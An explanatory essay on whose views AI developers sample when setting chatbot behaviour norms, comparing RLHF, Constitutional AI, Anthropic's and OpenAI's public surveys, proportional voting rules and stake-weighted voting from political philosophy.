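# Who should be overrepresented when sampling people to define AI behaviour norms

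## How people are sampled to set AI behaviour norms

People often disagree about how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, should respond to a request. For example, users differ on whether a model should give a straight opinion on a political question or present both sides, and on whether it should write a sexually explicit story. The companies that build the models have to choose a behaviour norm for each case, which is a rule or standard for how the model should respond. A company can write these norms down or have a model learn them from people's ratings. Either way, it can decide by itself or ask other people first. Asking people how a model should behave, through surveys, rating tasks or discussions, is called preference elicitation.

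A developer that wants outside opinion can't ask everyone, so it has to choose a sample. The usual ideal is a representative sample, which matches a stated population on chosen traits such as age or region. The alternative is oversampling, which means recruiting more members of a group than its share of the population would give. Groups that might be oversampled include people whom AI affects heavily and the workers who label its training data. The dispute over whether to oversample them is partly about fairness and partly about statistics. It is also about machine learning, because people's answers affect a model only through training.

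### Two routes from answers to behaviour

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that human raters prefer. Raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the best one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices to give higher scores to responses that raters would probably pick. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds until its responses score higher.

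Much RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, point out. Each response has a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 1 for A means that A wins about 73 per cent of the time. In its basic form, the method gives each response a single score for all raters together. Suppose 70 per cent of comparisons come from people who always prefer a blunt answer and 30 per cent from people who always prefer a gentle one. The blunt answer scores about 0.85 higher, and training pushes the model towards bluntness with everybody. Each comparison counts equally, so raters who judge more pairs have more influence. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting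 Black Box Reward Models*, describe reward models at OpenAI that learn from millions of human judgements, and warn that these models can also pick up labelling artefacts and unintended biases.

The other route is to use people's answers to change a rulebook that the developer trains the model to follow. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its rulebook a constitution, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. Developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

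Constitutional AI, Anthropic's original method for turning written principles into model behaviour, resembles RLHF with most of the human raters removed. It uses prompts and a list of principles of the form "Choose the response that is more X". For each prompt, a grader model decides which of two responses fits a principle better, and these decisions replace the human choices used in RLHF. A thousand people can therefore influence a whole model through a few pages of principles, without rating many thousands of responses, but somebody has to select, merge and reword what they said.

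A single model can also combine the two routes. Huang and colleagues trained one model on a constitution from the public and another on Anthropic's own, but both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback. Raters outside the public sample therefore shaped part of the "public" model's behaviour.

### Whom the developers asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that the team considered recruiting through social media advertisements, opinion pieces or its own contacts. It also considered a snowball sample, in which early participants recruit later ones, starting from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. That would have deliberately oversampled people whom the field has tended to leave out.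 The team chose a representative sample of US adults instead, as a "reasonable and manageable first step".

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 people to match the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography. It did not match them on race, because its demographic tools did not cover race. The sample could therefore have included too few or too many Black Americans.

Huang and colleagues also limited participation to people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, after pilots without this filter produced confused and off-topic statements. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. This figure is weak support, because the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT. It excluded people who never talk about AI, even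 if an AI system sorts their job applications.

For the survey in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, the UK, India, Kenya, Japan and elsewhere. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they had to be able to read English, which OpenAI lists as a source of selection bias.

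The United States has roughly 340 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or about 4 per cent. A sample of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to world population would include about 40 US residents. OpenAI's sample had around 330, about eight times as many, and included no residents of most countries.

How bad the overrepresentation of US residents looks depends on the population used for comparison. In a single sentence, OpenAI mentions both benefiting "all of humanity" and reflecting the values of "all the people we serve", which are different populations. If Americans make up more than 4 per cent of ChatGPT's users, the excess is smaller when measured against users than against humanity. OpenAI also calls the study an early experiment and says its pool was small relative to the global population, but it offers no argument that US residents should have the extra places. Existing samples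 already overrepresent some groups, and advocates of oversampling are in effect asking developers to choose those groups deliberately.

### How the developers combined the answers

Anthropic's participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

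Polis then sorted the participants into opinion groups by how they had voted. It placed each person on a two-dimensional map, so that people with similar votes lay close together, and looked for clusters. It found two. These were groups of opinion, which need not line up with any group defined by age, race or occupation. Each statement got a score called group-aware consensus, the product of the rates of agreement in the two groups:

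GAC(statement) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A has 80 per cent of the participants and 95 per cent of its members agree with a statement, while only 60 per cent of group B agree. Overall agreement is 88 per cent, but the score is the product of the two groups' rates, 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so the statement fails. If agreement in either group is below 72.3 per cent, the statement fails even if everyone in the other group agrees. The formula does not include group size, so one person's vote moves the score more in a small group than in a large one.

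Huang and colleagues present the score as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. They also describe the process as fair because "every participant has an equal ability to express their views and vote". Participants did have an equal ability to vote, but the score gives some votes more weight than others.

The team set the cut-off to match Anthropic's own constitution. It counted 95 distinct ideas there and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also contained 95. It merged statements that expressed the same idea, so an idea that many people had submitted independently appeared only once. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is not sure it made the right trade-off.

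The resulting public constitution consisted of statements that both groups could accept. It left out one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because the groups did not agree on either. About half of its concepts matched those in Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more stress on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small research model on the public constitution and a matching model on its own. The first showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two performed about equally in language and mathematics.

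Each of OpenAI's participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts on contested topics, ranked four ready-made responses to each prompt, explained the rankings, and scored criteria for a good response. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models, not the participants, used these disagreements to draft amendments to the Spec. OpenAI's internal review adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

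Two features of this procedure matter for small groups. First, OpenAI looked for preferences "shared across the crowd" and left disagreement within the crowd to future research, so a view held only by a minority had little chance of becoming an amendment. Second, OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, who had judged particular responses and might not have recognised the general rules inferred from their choices.

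A later release put the same participants' answers to another use and spelled out the arithmetic. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published the criteria that people had rated for each prompt, for example that a response about universal basic income should cite real pilot schemes. Participants rated six criteria per prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. In the full version of the dataset, a response earns points for every criterion it satisfies:

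points = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The researchers then divide the total by the highest achievable score. Multiplying by the fourth root of the number of raters gives a criterion more weight when more people rate it, but the weight grows slowly. The multiplier is 2 with 16 raters and reaches 3 only with 81. Each criterion that a participant wrote in had one rater, its author, because nobody else saw it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average is therefore worth 5 × 2 = 10 points, the same as one that a single person writes in and rates 10, which gives that person far more influence than any one of the 16.

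To make the core version, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria for each prompt and kept up to four that had the highest average ratings and did not conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool". One of their examples is a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The core version lacks two criteria found in the full version, one for including relevant Islamic context and another for leaving out moral or religious commentary unless the user wanted it.

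In a follow-up test, the full and core versions ranked pairs of responses the same way about 90 per cent of the time. But every response in that test was either the crowd's earlier favourite or a rewrite of it, so the test would barely detect whether pruning had removed a minority's criteria. Hitzig and colleagues do not claim to have a correct way of combining preferences, and they offer CoVal mainly as a tool for research and diagnosis.

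### Who wrote the 2026 rulebooks

Both companies revised their rulebooks in 2026, and the people on record as taking part are mostly their own staff. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), published in January, introduces a document describing the company's vision for Claude's values and behaviour. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists five people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors as authors on its title page. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, according to the preface. The document thanks Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers, and mentions no sample of the public.

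The outside reviewers somewhat broadened the group consulted, but a company's chosen reviewers are not a sample of any population. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that two months later, nearly 81,000 Claude.ai users, about eighty times the number of participants in the 2023 exercise, accepted an invitation to describe how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. These respondents were self-selected and already used the product, and they described their hopes and fears rather than voting on rules.

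According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and a broad set of people from across the company approves the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of it. The company says that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, which it receives through forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input, such as the 2025 survey.

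In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models become more capable and take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. It is unclear whether OpenAI used a new round of survey answers in the revision. Amendments from the 2025 survey may remain in the text, but OpenAI was not obliged to keep them.

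In 2023 Anthropic wrote of "the outsized role we as developers play in selecting these values". By that measure, AI companies' staff still have the most say over behaviour norms, and every argument about who should be in a public sample concerns the share of influence they leave to others.

### Four things "overrepresented" can mean

Opinion groups in Anthropic's work and US residents in OpenAI's both had more influence than their share of the relevant population would give them, but in different ways. People who argue about overrepresentation often switch between four meanings of the word.

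A group can hold more places in the sample than its population share. It can also hold more of the total weight. Researchers who combine answers often multiply each one by a number, the survey weight, and a group's weight share is the part of the total that it holds after this step. Places and weight come apart easily. Take a group that makes up 10 per cent of a population, and suppose a developer recruits 300 of its members for a sample of 1,000. The group has 30 per cent of the places. Now the developer gives each of the 300 a weight of 1/3 and each of the other 700 a weight of 9/7:

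| | Share of population | Places in sample | Weight per person | Total weight | Weight share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 10% | 300 | 1/3 | 100 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 90% | 700 | 9/7 | 900 | 90% |

The group has three times its proportional number of places but only its proportional weight. The developer therefore learns more about what its members think without giving them extra influence on the overall result. OpenAI describes no such correction for its US residents, and the CoVal formula has no term for country. US residents held a third of the places, so if they rated about as many prompts as everyone else, they also had about a third of the weight.

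A group can also be overrepresented in a discussion. If it has three of the ten people at a table when its population share would give it one, the others hear more of its arguments and may change their minds. Weighting the final vote does not undo that. Something similar can happen on Polis without any conversation, because extra participants from a group can submit extra statements, which remain open for voting however the organisers weight the votes.

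Finally, a group can have a special power, such as a veto. In Anthropic's exercise, either opinion group, whatever its size, could block a statement by withholding agreement. OpenAI's internal reviewers had more power over the survey's proposals, since they could set one aside even if every respondent favoured it.

Someone who wants data workers overrepresented could mean that they should have more places in the sample, more weight in the result, or a veto. A researcher might recruit 300 of them to learn what they think of rules on violent content, then weight their answers back down so that the extra places give them no extra power. A union that wants these workers to be able to block such a rule is asking for a veto, which they could hold with a single seat.

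## The view that everyone should count equally

The simplest answer to that union is that data workers should have the same say as nurses, programmers and people who have never used a chatbot. On this view, a developer may still oversample a group to learn more about it, but no group should have extra influence on the result.

The main argument comes from democratic theory. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, holds that a just society advances everyone's interests equally, but that its members will disagree about what this requires. If the society enacts one side's theory of fairness, everyone else has to take it on trust that they count as equals. If everyone has an equal say, even people who lose the vote can see that they had one. Christiano calls this standard public equality. The standard applies fairly directly to behaviour norms. A developer might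 be right that fairness requires giving some group double weight, but people who reject its reasoning would see only that their own answers counted half as much.

Christiano's argument fits best where people have roughly equal stakes in how things go. He thinks this is true of many modern states because so much depends on shared laws, courts and schools. It may not be true of chatbots, since a norm about how a model discusses eating disorders matters a great deal to some users and hardly at all to others. Christiano allows that people can also have equal stakes outside such a closely shared society, but he says those cases are less clear. The case for an equal say over chatbots therefore needs more support.

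### The trouble with unequal weights

One reason to keep weights equal anyway is that stakes are hard to measure. The norm on eating disorders affects people who have one, their parents, their doctors, and dieters whom a cautious model refuses to help. A survey could ask each of them how much the norm matters to them, but if a higher number brings more weight, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example of the same temptation with ordinary ratings. If two evaluators give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3, honest ratings average 5, but the third can pull the average down to 4 by reporting 0.

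A developer could use outside evidence instead, such as diagnoses or hours of use, but its choice of which evidence counts can decide the result. Suppose 90 per cent of a group favour a stricter rule, against 42 per cent of everyone else, and the group makes up 10 per cent of the population. Overall support is 46.8 per cent, so the rule fails. If the developer doubles the group's share of the total weight to 20 per cent, support rises to 51.6 per cent and the rule passes, although nobody has changed their mind. A developer that wanted the opposite result could look for another group with a plausible claim. Choosing people by lot makes this harder, and a16z crypto's *Algorithms for fair, manipulation-robust, and transparent sortition* lists resistance to subversion by organisers as one attraction of lotteries.

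In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed giving every adult a vote and educated people more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes the "demographic objection" to such schemes: any test of expertise will probably favour people from similar backgrounds, who share the same biases. The objection applies less to advocates of oversampling, who mostly want to favour people whom such tests leave out. But someone still has to write a test to decide whom to favour.

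Voting theorists express equal weight as a condition called anonymity, which requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues note that this condition forbids weighted voting, and they leave open whether AI developers should accept it, since some evaluators have more experience than others. Taken literally, anonymity would also forbid the survey weights that correct an unrepresentative sample. If a survey reaches too few young people, giving their answers more weight violates anonymity among the respondents but restores equality in the population, which is the kind Christiano's argument supports.

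### Choosing people by lottery

The case for equal weight also depends on the claim that a random sample can represent the people it leaves out. It can do this reasonably well for a single yes-or-no question, where a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, whether the population is one million or eight billion.

A rulebook answers many questions at once. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats each answer as one random person's view on one random yes-or-no issue. The question is how many answers a developer needs before every rulebook it might choose agrees with the sample about as often as with the population. A number proportional to the following is enough:

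(V / ε²) × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

ε is the largest gap between sample and population that the developer will accept, and δ is the accepted chance of a larger one. V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of possible rulebooks is. The formula does not include the size of the population. Halving the gap requires at least four times as many answers. A more flexible set of rulebooks also requires more answers, because it is more likely to contain one that fits the quirks of the people in the sample. The formula omits a constant, so a developer can't use it to work out whether 1,000 people are enough.

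Qiu's result assumes random draws, but real samples include only people who agreed to take part. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, studied this problem in mini-publics, small bodies of people who deliberate on behalf of a larger public. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, but typically only 2 to 5 per cent accept, and graduates accept more often than others. The organisers then draw the panel from these volunteers by a lottery with quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

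Quotas that make a panel match the population conflict with giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection when some groups volunteer more than others. Suppose half the population are graduates, but 80 of 100 volunteers are. If a panel of ten must include five graduates, each graduate volunteer has a 6.25 per cent chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 25 per cent chance. Giving every volunteer the same 10 per cent chance would produce a panel with about eight graduates.

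When a panel must meet quotas on six or seven traits at once, some volunteers can have almost no chance of being selected. In one assembly with 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an equal chance for everyone would have been 6.4 per cent. The algorithm then in wide use, which filled the panel one person at a time, gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03 per cent or less. Flanigan and colleagues replaced it with a rule called leximin, which raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Their program builds a set of panels that meet the quotas and calculates how often to draw each one. It adds panels until adding more would not make the chances fairer, then draws one at random. In the same assembly, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6 per cent.

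The organisers of a Michigan panel turned the program's output into a list of 1,000 possible panels and picked one with lottery machines during a live broadcast. Volunteers could count how many of the listed panels included them, which comes close to the visible equality that Christiano asks for.

Leximin evens out chances only among volunteers, and quotas correct only for traits the organisers thought to include. Someone who ignores the invitation because she distrusts AI companies may have little in common with a volunteer of the same age and education. People outside a developer's sample also get no later vote on the norms. Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* describes how Ireland turned to a group of ordinary people in 2016 to break its deadlock over abortion, but the whole electorate then voted on the question in a referendum.

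### Equal among whom?

As with the US residents in OpenAI's survey, a group's fair share depends on the population used for comparison. Suppose a religious community makes up 1 per cent of one country, 10 per cent of a model's users and 25 per cent of humanity. These figures are invented. A developer gives the community 100 places in a sample of 1,000, and every answer has the same weight:

| Reference population | Community's share | Proportional places | What 100 places amount to |
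|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of one country | 1% | 10 | Ten times its share |
| The model's users | 10% | 100 | Exactly its share |
| All people | 25% | 250 | Two-fifths of its share |

There is a case for each population. Citizens of one country share laws and institutions, so they come closest to Christiano's equal stakes, but a chatbot built on their answers also talks to people elsewhere. Users live with the model's behaviour every day, but who becomes a user depends on the company's prices and marketing, and users don't include a job applicant whose CV an employer feeds to the model. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone whom the system will affect, which for a widely used model could mean nearly all of humanity. This group leaves out the fewest people, but its members have very different stakes, which weakens Christiano's argument for counting them equally.

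A developer could also treat countries as equals. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, trained a separate model of moral preferences for each of 197 countries and gave each model one vote. A resident of a small country then has far more influence than a resident of India.

Conitzer and colleagues discuss building several AI systems, perhaps one per country. This would spare some minorities from living under other people's norms, but it would also divide people, and systems with different goals might come into conflict. Each system would still need its own reference population.

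### When the same majority always wins

Even once the population has been chosen, equal votes can produce very unequal results. Chandak and colleagues point out that if the same 51 per cent of voters agree on every issue, they win every decision.

The usual defence of majority rule is that people who lose one vote will win others. The Rae–Taylor theorem formalises this by showing that if each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting their way. The assumption fails when the same people keep ending up on the same side.

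Standard training can make the imbalance worse. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in an idealised setting, reward learning ranks responses as a voting method called the Borda count does. A response's score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. This tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable when there are many alternatives, but when there are only two, the larger group's favourite wins. Training then pushes the model towards the winner with a strength β. In the earlier example, where raters split 70 to 30 between blunt and gentle answers, a model that starts evenly balanced ends with odds of (7/3)^β in favour of bluntness. At β = 1 it is blunt 70 per cent of the time, and at β = 5 nearly 99 per cent.

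In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Dominik Peters proposes keeping votes equal but changing how developers combine them. Suppose 60 per cent of raters dislike emojis and 40 per cent enjoy them. If a developer decides each prompt separately by majority vote, the response without emojis wins every time. Peters would track each rater's answers across all the prompts and use a proportional rule, which would favour emojis on about 40 per cent of the prompts.

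One such rule dates from the 1890s and is named after its inventor, Phragmén. Imagine seven people who disagree with three others on ten issues in a row. Majority rule gives the seven all ten decisions. Under Phragmén's rule, each decision costs 1, and the people who get their way split the cost equally. The rule picks the side whose members would have the lower running total per person:

| Issue | Running total if the seven win | Running total if the three win | Winner |
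|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | The seven |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | The seven |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | The three |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | The seven |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | The seven |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | The three |
| 7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | The seven |
| 8 | 0.86 | 1.00 | The seven |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie, broken for the seven |
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.00 | The three |

Under Phragmén's rule, the seven people win 7 issues and the three win 3, and nobody has extra weight. But the average person gets their way on 5.8 issues, compared with 7 under majority rule, because each win for the three disappoints seven people.

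Spreading satisfaction more evenly can reduce average satisfaction much less when people don't form two solid blocs. Chandak and colleagues re-ran US local, state and federal elections using ballots from counties in Colorado and California. One proportional rule spread satisfaction more evenly among voters than the actual method did, with almost no loss in average satisfaction.

Their experiment with 197 countries tested whether balanced data would be enough without a proportional rule. They trained one combined model on 100 answers from each country about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, then compared its choices with votes among separate models for each country. On 100 decisions designed to provoke disagreement, the combined model chose the option with the most votes 84 per cent of the time. In this small test, equal amounts of data from every country still produced a model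 that mostly chose the option preferred by the largest bloc, while the proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly across countries.

### Where proportional rules fall short

Alternating between groups' preferences works better for emoji use than for safety, because a model that helps with a dangerous request three times in ten satisfies nobody. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) looked for a fixed rule that would still give each group its share over time. They represent each person's preferences as a direction, set by how much that person values each feature of an option. If 70 per cent of people point one way and 30 per cent point the opposite way, the ordinary average points the same way as the majority, and the minority never gets what it wants.

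Baharav and colleagues instead use the angular mean, the direction that minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's preferences. Here it lies 54 degrees from the majority and 126 from the minority. If options vary evenly in all directions, the rule agrees with each group on a share of comparisons equal to 1 − angle/180, which is 70 per cent for the majority and 30 per cent for the minority. But because the two groups' preferences are exact opposites in this extreme case, any direction between them has to give weight to some feature that neither group cares about, and the minority gets its 30 per cent more or less by chance. In the researchers' three real datasets, on moral dilemmas, kidney allocation and food donations, people agreed so much that every rule did well. The choice of rule mattered once the researchers altered the data to increase disagreement.

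Peters lists several open problems. Developers would need datasets that link each rater's answers across prompts, but each rater can judge only a few prompts. Proportionality might be lost when a developer fits the reward model or trains the language model on it. Raters' choices also reflect both taste and judgements of quality, and if 30 per cent of raters believe something false, that does not entitle them to 30 per cent of the answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) develops a method for building population shares into the training itself.

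Small or loosely united groups get little from the guarantees. Under one of the main conditions that Chandak and colleagues study, a group of 30 per cent of voters who agree with one another on only five of ten issues is guaranteed one decision, while a group of 3 per cent is guaranteed none.

The most serious gap is that the rule ignores how much each issue matters to people. Suppose the three people in the ten-issue example belong to a religious minority. Issue 4 is whether a model may help identify members of their religion from photographs, and the other nine issues concern tone and formatting. The three lose issue 4 because they have just won issue 3. If they had pretended not to care about issue 3, they would have won issue 4, with a running total of 0.33 against the majority's 0.57. Chandak and colleagues note that every proportional rule sometimes rewards such misreporting.

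They also suggest letting voters mark some issues as more important. For example, each person could get ten points to spread over the ten issues, which keeps everyone's total influence equal. In a population of 100, a minority of 30 could put all its points on the photograph rule and win by 300 to 70 if everyone else spread theirs evenly. A minority of three doing the same would lose by 97 to 30, however much the result affected them.

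## More say for those affected, or for those subjected

The photograph rule decides whether strangers can use a photograph to pick out the three members of the religious minority, while the other 97 people may barely notice the result. In a straight vote, the three would win only if each of their votes counted about 33 times as much as anyone else's, which sounds unfair to the 97. Some political philosophers hold that people should have more say in a decision when they have more to lose from it, and a few have worked out how much more.

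Their view is one answer to the boundary problem, the question of who belongs to the group that makes a decision. Voting can't solve it because, as the philosophers Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson point out, a vote on who may vote raises the same question again. States mostly rely on borders and citizenship. An AI company with users in most countries has neither, so its staff have to answer the question whenever they recruit a sample.

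Political theorists mostly debate two principles for who should have a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone whom the decision-making body binds or coerces.

### What touches all

The all-affected principle goes back to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, which *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) translates as "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The maxim came from private law, where it applied to guardians who shared responsibility for a ward. Read literally, it gives each person a veto, not just a vote. It also covers only people whom a decision touches "similarly", so it doesn't help when a chatbot's rule matters enormously to one person and hardly at all to another.

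In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form, that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but listed some awkward consequences. A person might get a vote on a city's schools but not on its building rules. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had suggested, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections. The friend's point applies at least as well to an American chatbot, which people in Latin America talk to directly.

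In 2007 the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle requires including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everyone in the world. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends partly on who decides. For example, if a company asks only its users whether its model may identify strangers from photographs, and they say yes, the rule affects millions of people who have never used the model and had no say. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then can't set limits on who gets a say, which was its original purpose. It therefore gives a developer little help in choosing a sample of 1,000 people.

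Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, defends a narrower version. He counts only effects on essential interests, meaning people's interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives. Losing access to education or security counts, but failing to get a seat at a new film does not. People's claims to a say are proportional to how much a decision affects these interests. Warren also points out that people can have a say without a vote, through public argument, protest, legal standing or representation by an advocacy group. He thinks Goodin's conclusion looks absurd only if every effect, however small, earns an equal right to vote.

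Warren's filter would exclude many of a chatbot's rules. Hardly anyone has an essential interest in whether a chatbot uses emojis, but many people have one in whether it helps a stalker find an address. A developer could ask a general sample about emojis, but make a special effort to include people who have been stalked when asking about requests for addresses.

Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a "democratic tripwire". If a decision harms people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, and the remedy may be a legal right instead of a vote. They also note that many institutions already give more influence to people with more at stake. Parents and teachers can join a school's parent–teacher association, for example, while other local residents usually can't. A developer could similarly hold separate panels on separate norms.

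None of this so far requires giving one participant more weight than another. Hayward, in *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle*, proposes that people should have "an equal hand" in shaping the collective norms that significantly affect them. Goodin (2024), in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, observes that a state's laws affect some citizens more than others, yet each gets the same one vote on all of them. A developer who followed either author would recruit a wider range of people and weight them equally.

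### Power in proportion to stakes

The argument for unequal weight comes from Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*. They propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much the choice between the options changes each person's interests. Feeling strongly about an issue is not enough. Applied to votes, the principle gives:

weight of person i = stake of i / sum of everyone's stakes

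Suppose 100 people have to decide whether a chatbot may set calorie targets for users who mention an eating disorder. Five of them have an eating disorder and a stake of 10 each, and the other 95 have a stake of 1 each. If votes are weighted by stake, the five hold 50 of the 145 votes, or 34.5 per cent, which is almost seven times their share of the group. They need 23 allies among the other 95 for a majority, compared with 46 if everyone's vote counted equally.

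Brighouse and Fleurbaey think giving more say to people with more at stake treats people with more respect than equal votes do. When stakes differ greatly, equal votes let people who hardly care overrule people whose lives depend on the result. They agree with Christiano that equal votes are right where stakes are roughly equal, which they think is usually true of national elections. The two sides could therefore agree about elections but disagree about chatbots, depending on how unequal they think the stakes are.

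They also appeal to autonomy. People already decide for themselves what to think and where to live, because those choices mainly concern them. Proportional power extends this idea to shared decisions. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people facing three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail, so everyone loses the vote they care about most. If votes are weighted by stake, and the person most affected by each proposal has a stake of 10 while the others have 1 each, that person holds 83 per cent of the weight and all three proposals pass.

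Brighouse and Fleurbaey's last argument is a small theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x. For a choice between options x and y, that person's weight is:

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

The function f can give extra importance to people who are badly off, but suppose for now that it leaves the numbers unchanged. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the option with the higher total across all the people always wins, because the supporters' combined weight equals their total gain and the opponents' combined weight equals their total loss.

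This also prevents voting from going round in circles. Suppose three groups of equal size disagree about how a chatbot should respond to questions about dieting. The numbers, which are invented, show how well each response serves a typical member of each group:

| | Refuse | Answer with a warning | Answer plainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recovering from an eating disorder | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| People who want advice with some caution | 0 | 3 | 2 |
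| People who would rather get a refusal than a lecture | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 5 |

With equal votes, refusing beats a warning by two groups to one, a warning beats a plain answer, and a plain answer beats refusing, so whichever response the developer picks, a majority prefers another. With weighted votes, refusing beats a warning by 10 to 3. It also beats a plain answer by 10 to 4, because in that contest the recovering group has a weight of 10 and the other two groups have 2 each. A plain answer beats a warning by 3 to 2, so the weighted votes rank the responses in the same order as the totals, with no cycle.

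In the contest with a plain answer, the recovering group's weight of 10 outweighs the other two groups' weights of 2 each. A plain answer beats a warning by 3 to 2, so the ranking matches the totals and has no cycle.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone, not which side they are on, so a developer that knew everyone's stakes could not simply add them up instead of holding a vote. For example, a developer may know that rules about eating disorders matter a great deal to people who have one, without knowing whether they want more caution or more frankness.

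Having a stake is also different from having expertise. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let experts influence a decision by persuading others but give them no extra votes, because knowledge doesn't entitle them to represent other people's interests. Children have stakes but may be unable to judge their own interests, so suitable trustees should hold part of their share. Parents may be the best trustees for a child's immediate needs, while the whole electorate can represent children's long-term political interests. A developer who surveys only adults about how a chatbot should talk to twelve-year-olds would have to decide who represents the children.

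### How large is a stake?

In the calorie example, the figure of 10 did most of the work. Other figures give very different results:

| Stake of each of the five | Their weight share | Allies they need among the other 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 46 |
| 5 | 20.8% | 36 |
| 10 | 34.5% | 23 |
| 20 | 51.3% | 0 |

At 20, the five can decide the question by themselves. Angell and Huseby say that a person's stake depends on how many of their interests a decision affects, how important those interests are to them, and how strongly the decision affects each one. A developer would have to compare these across people, and might need their medical records. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting such data might invade privacy.

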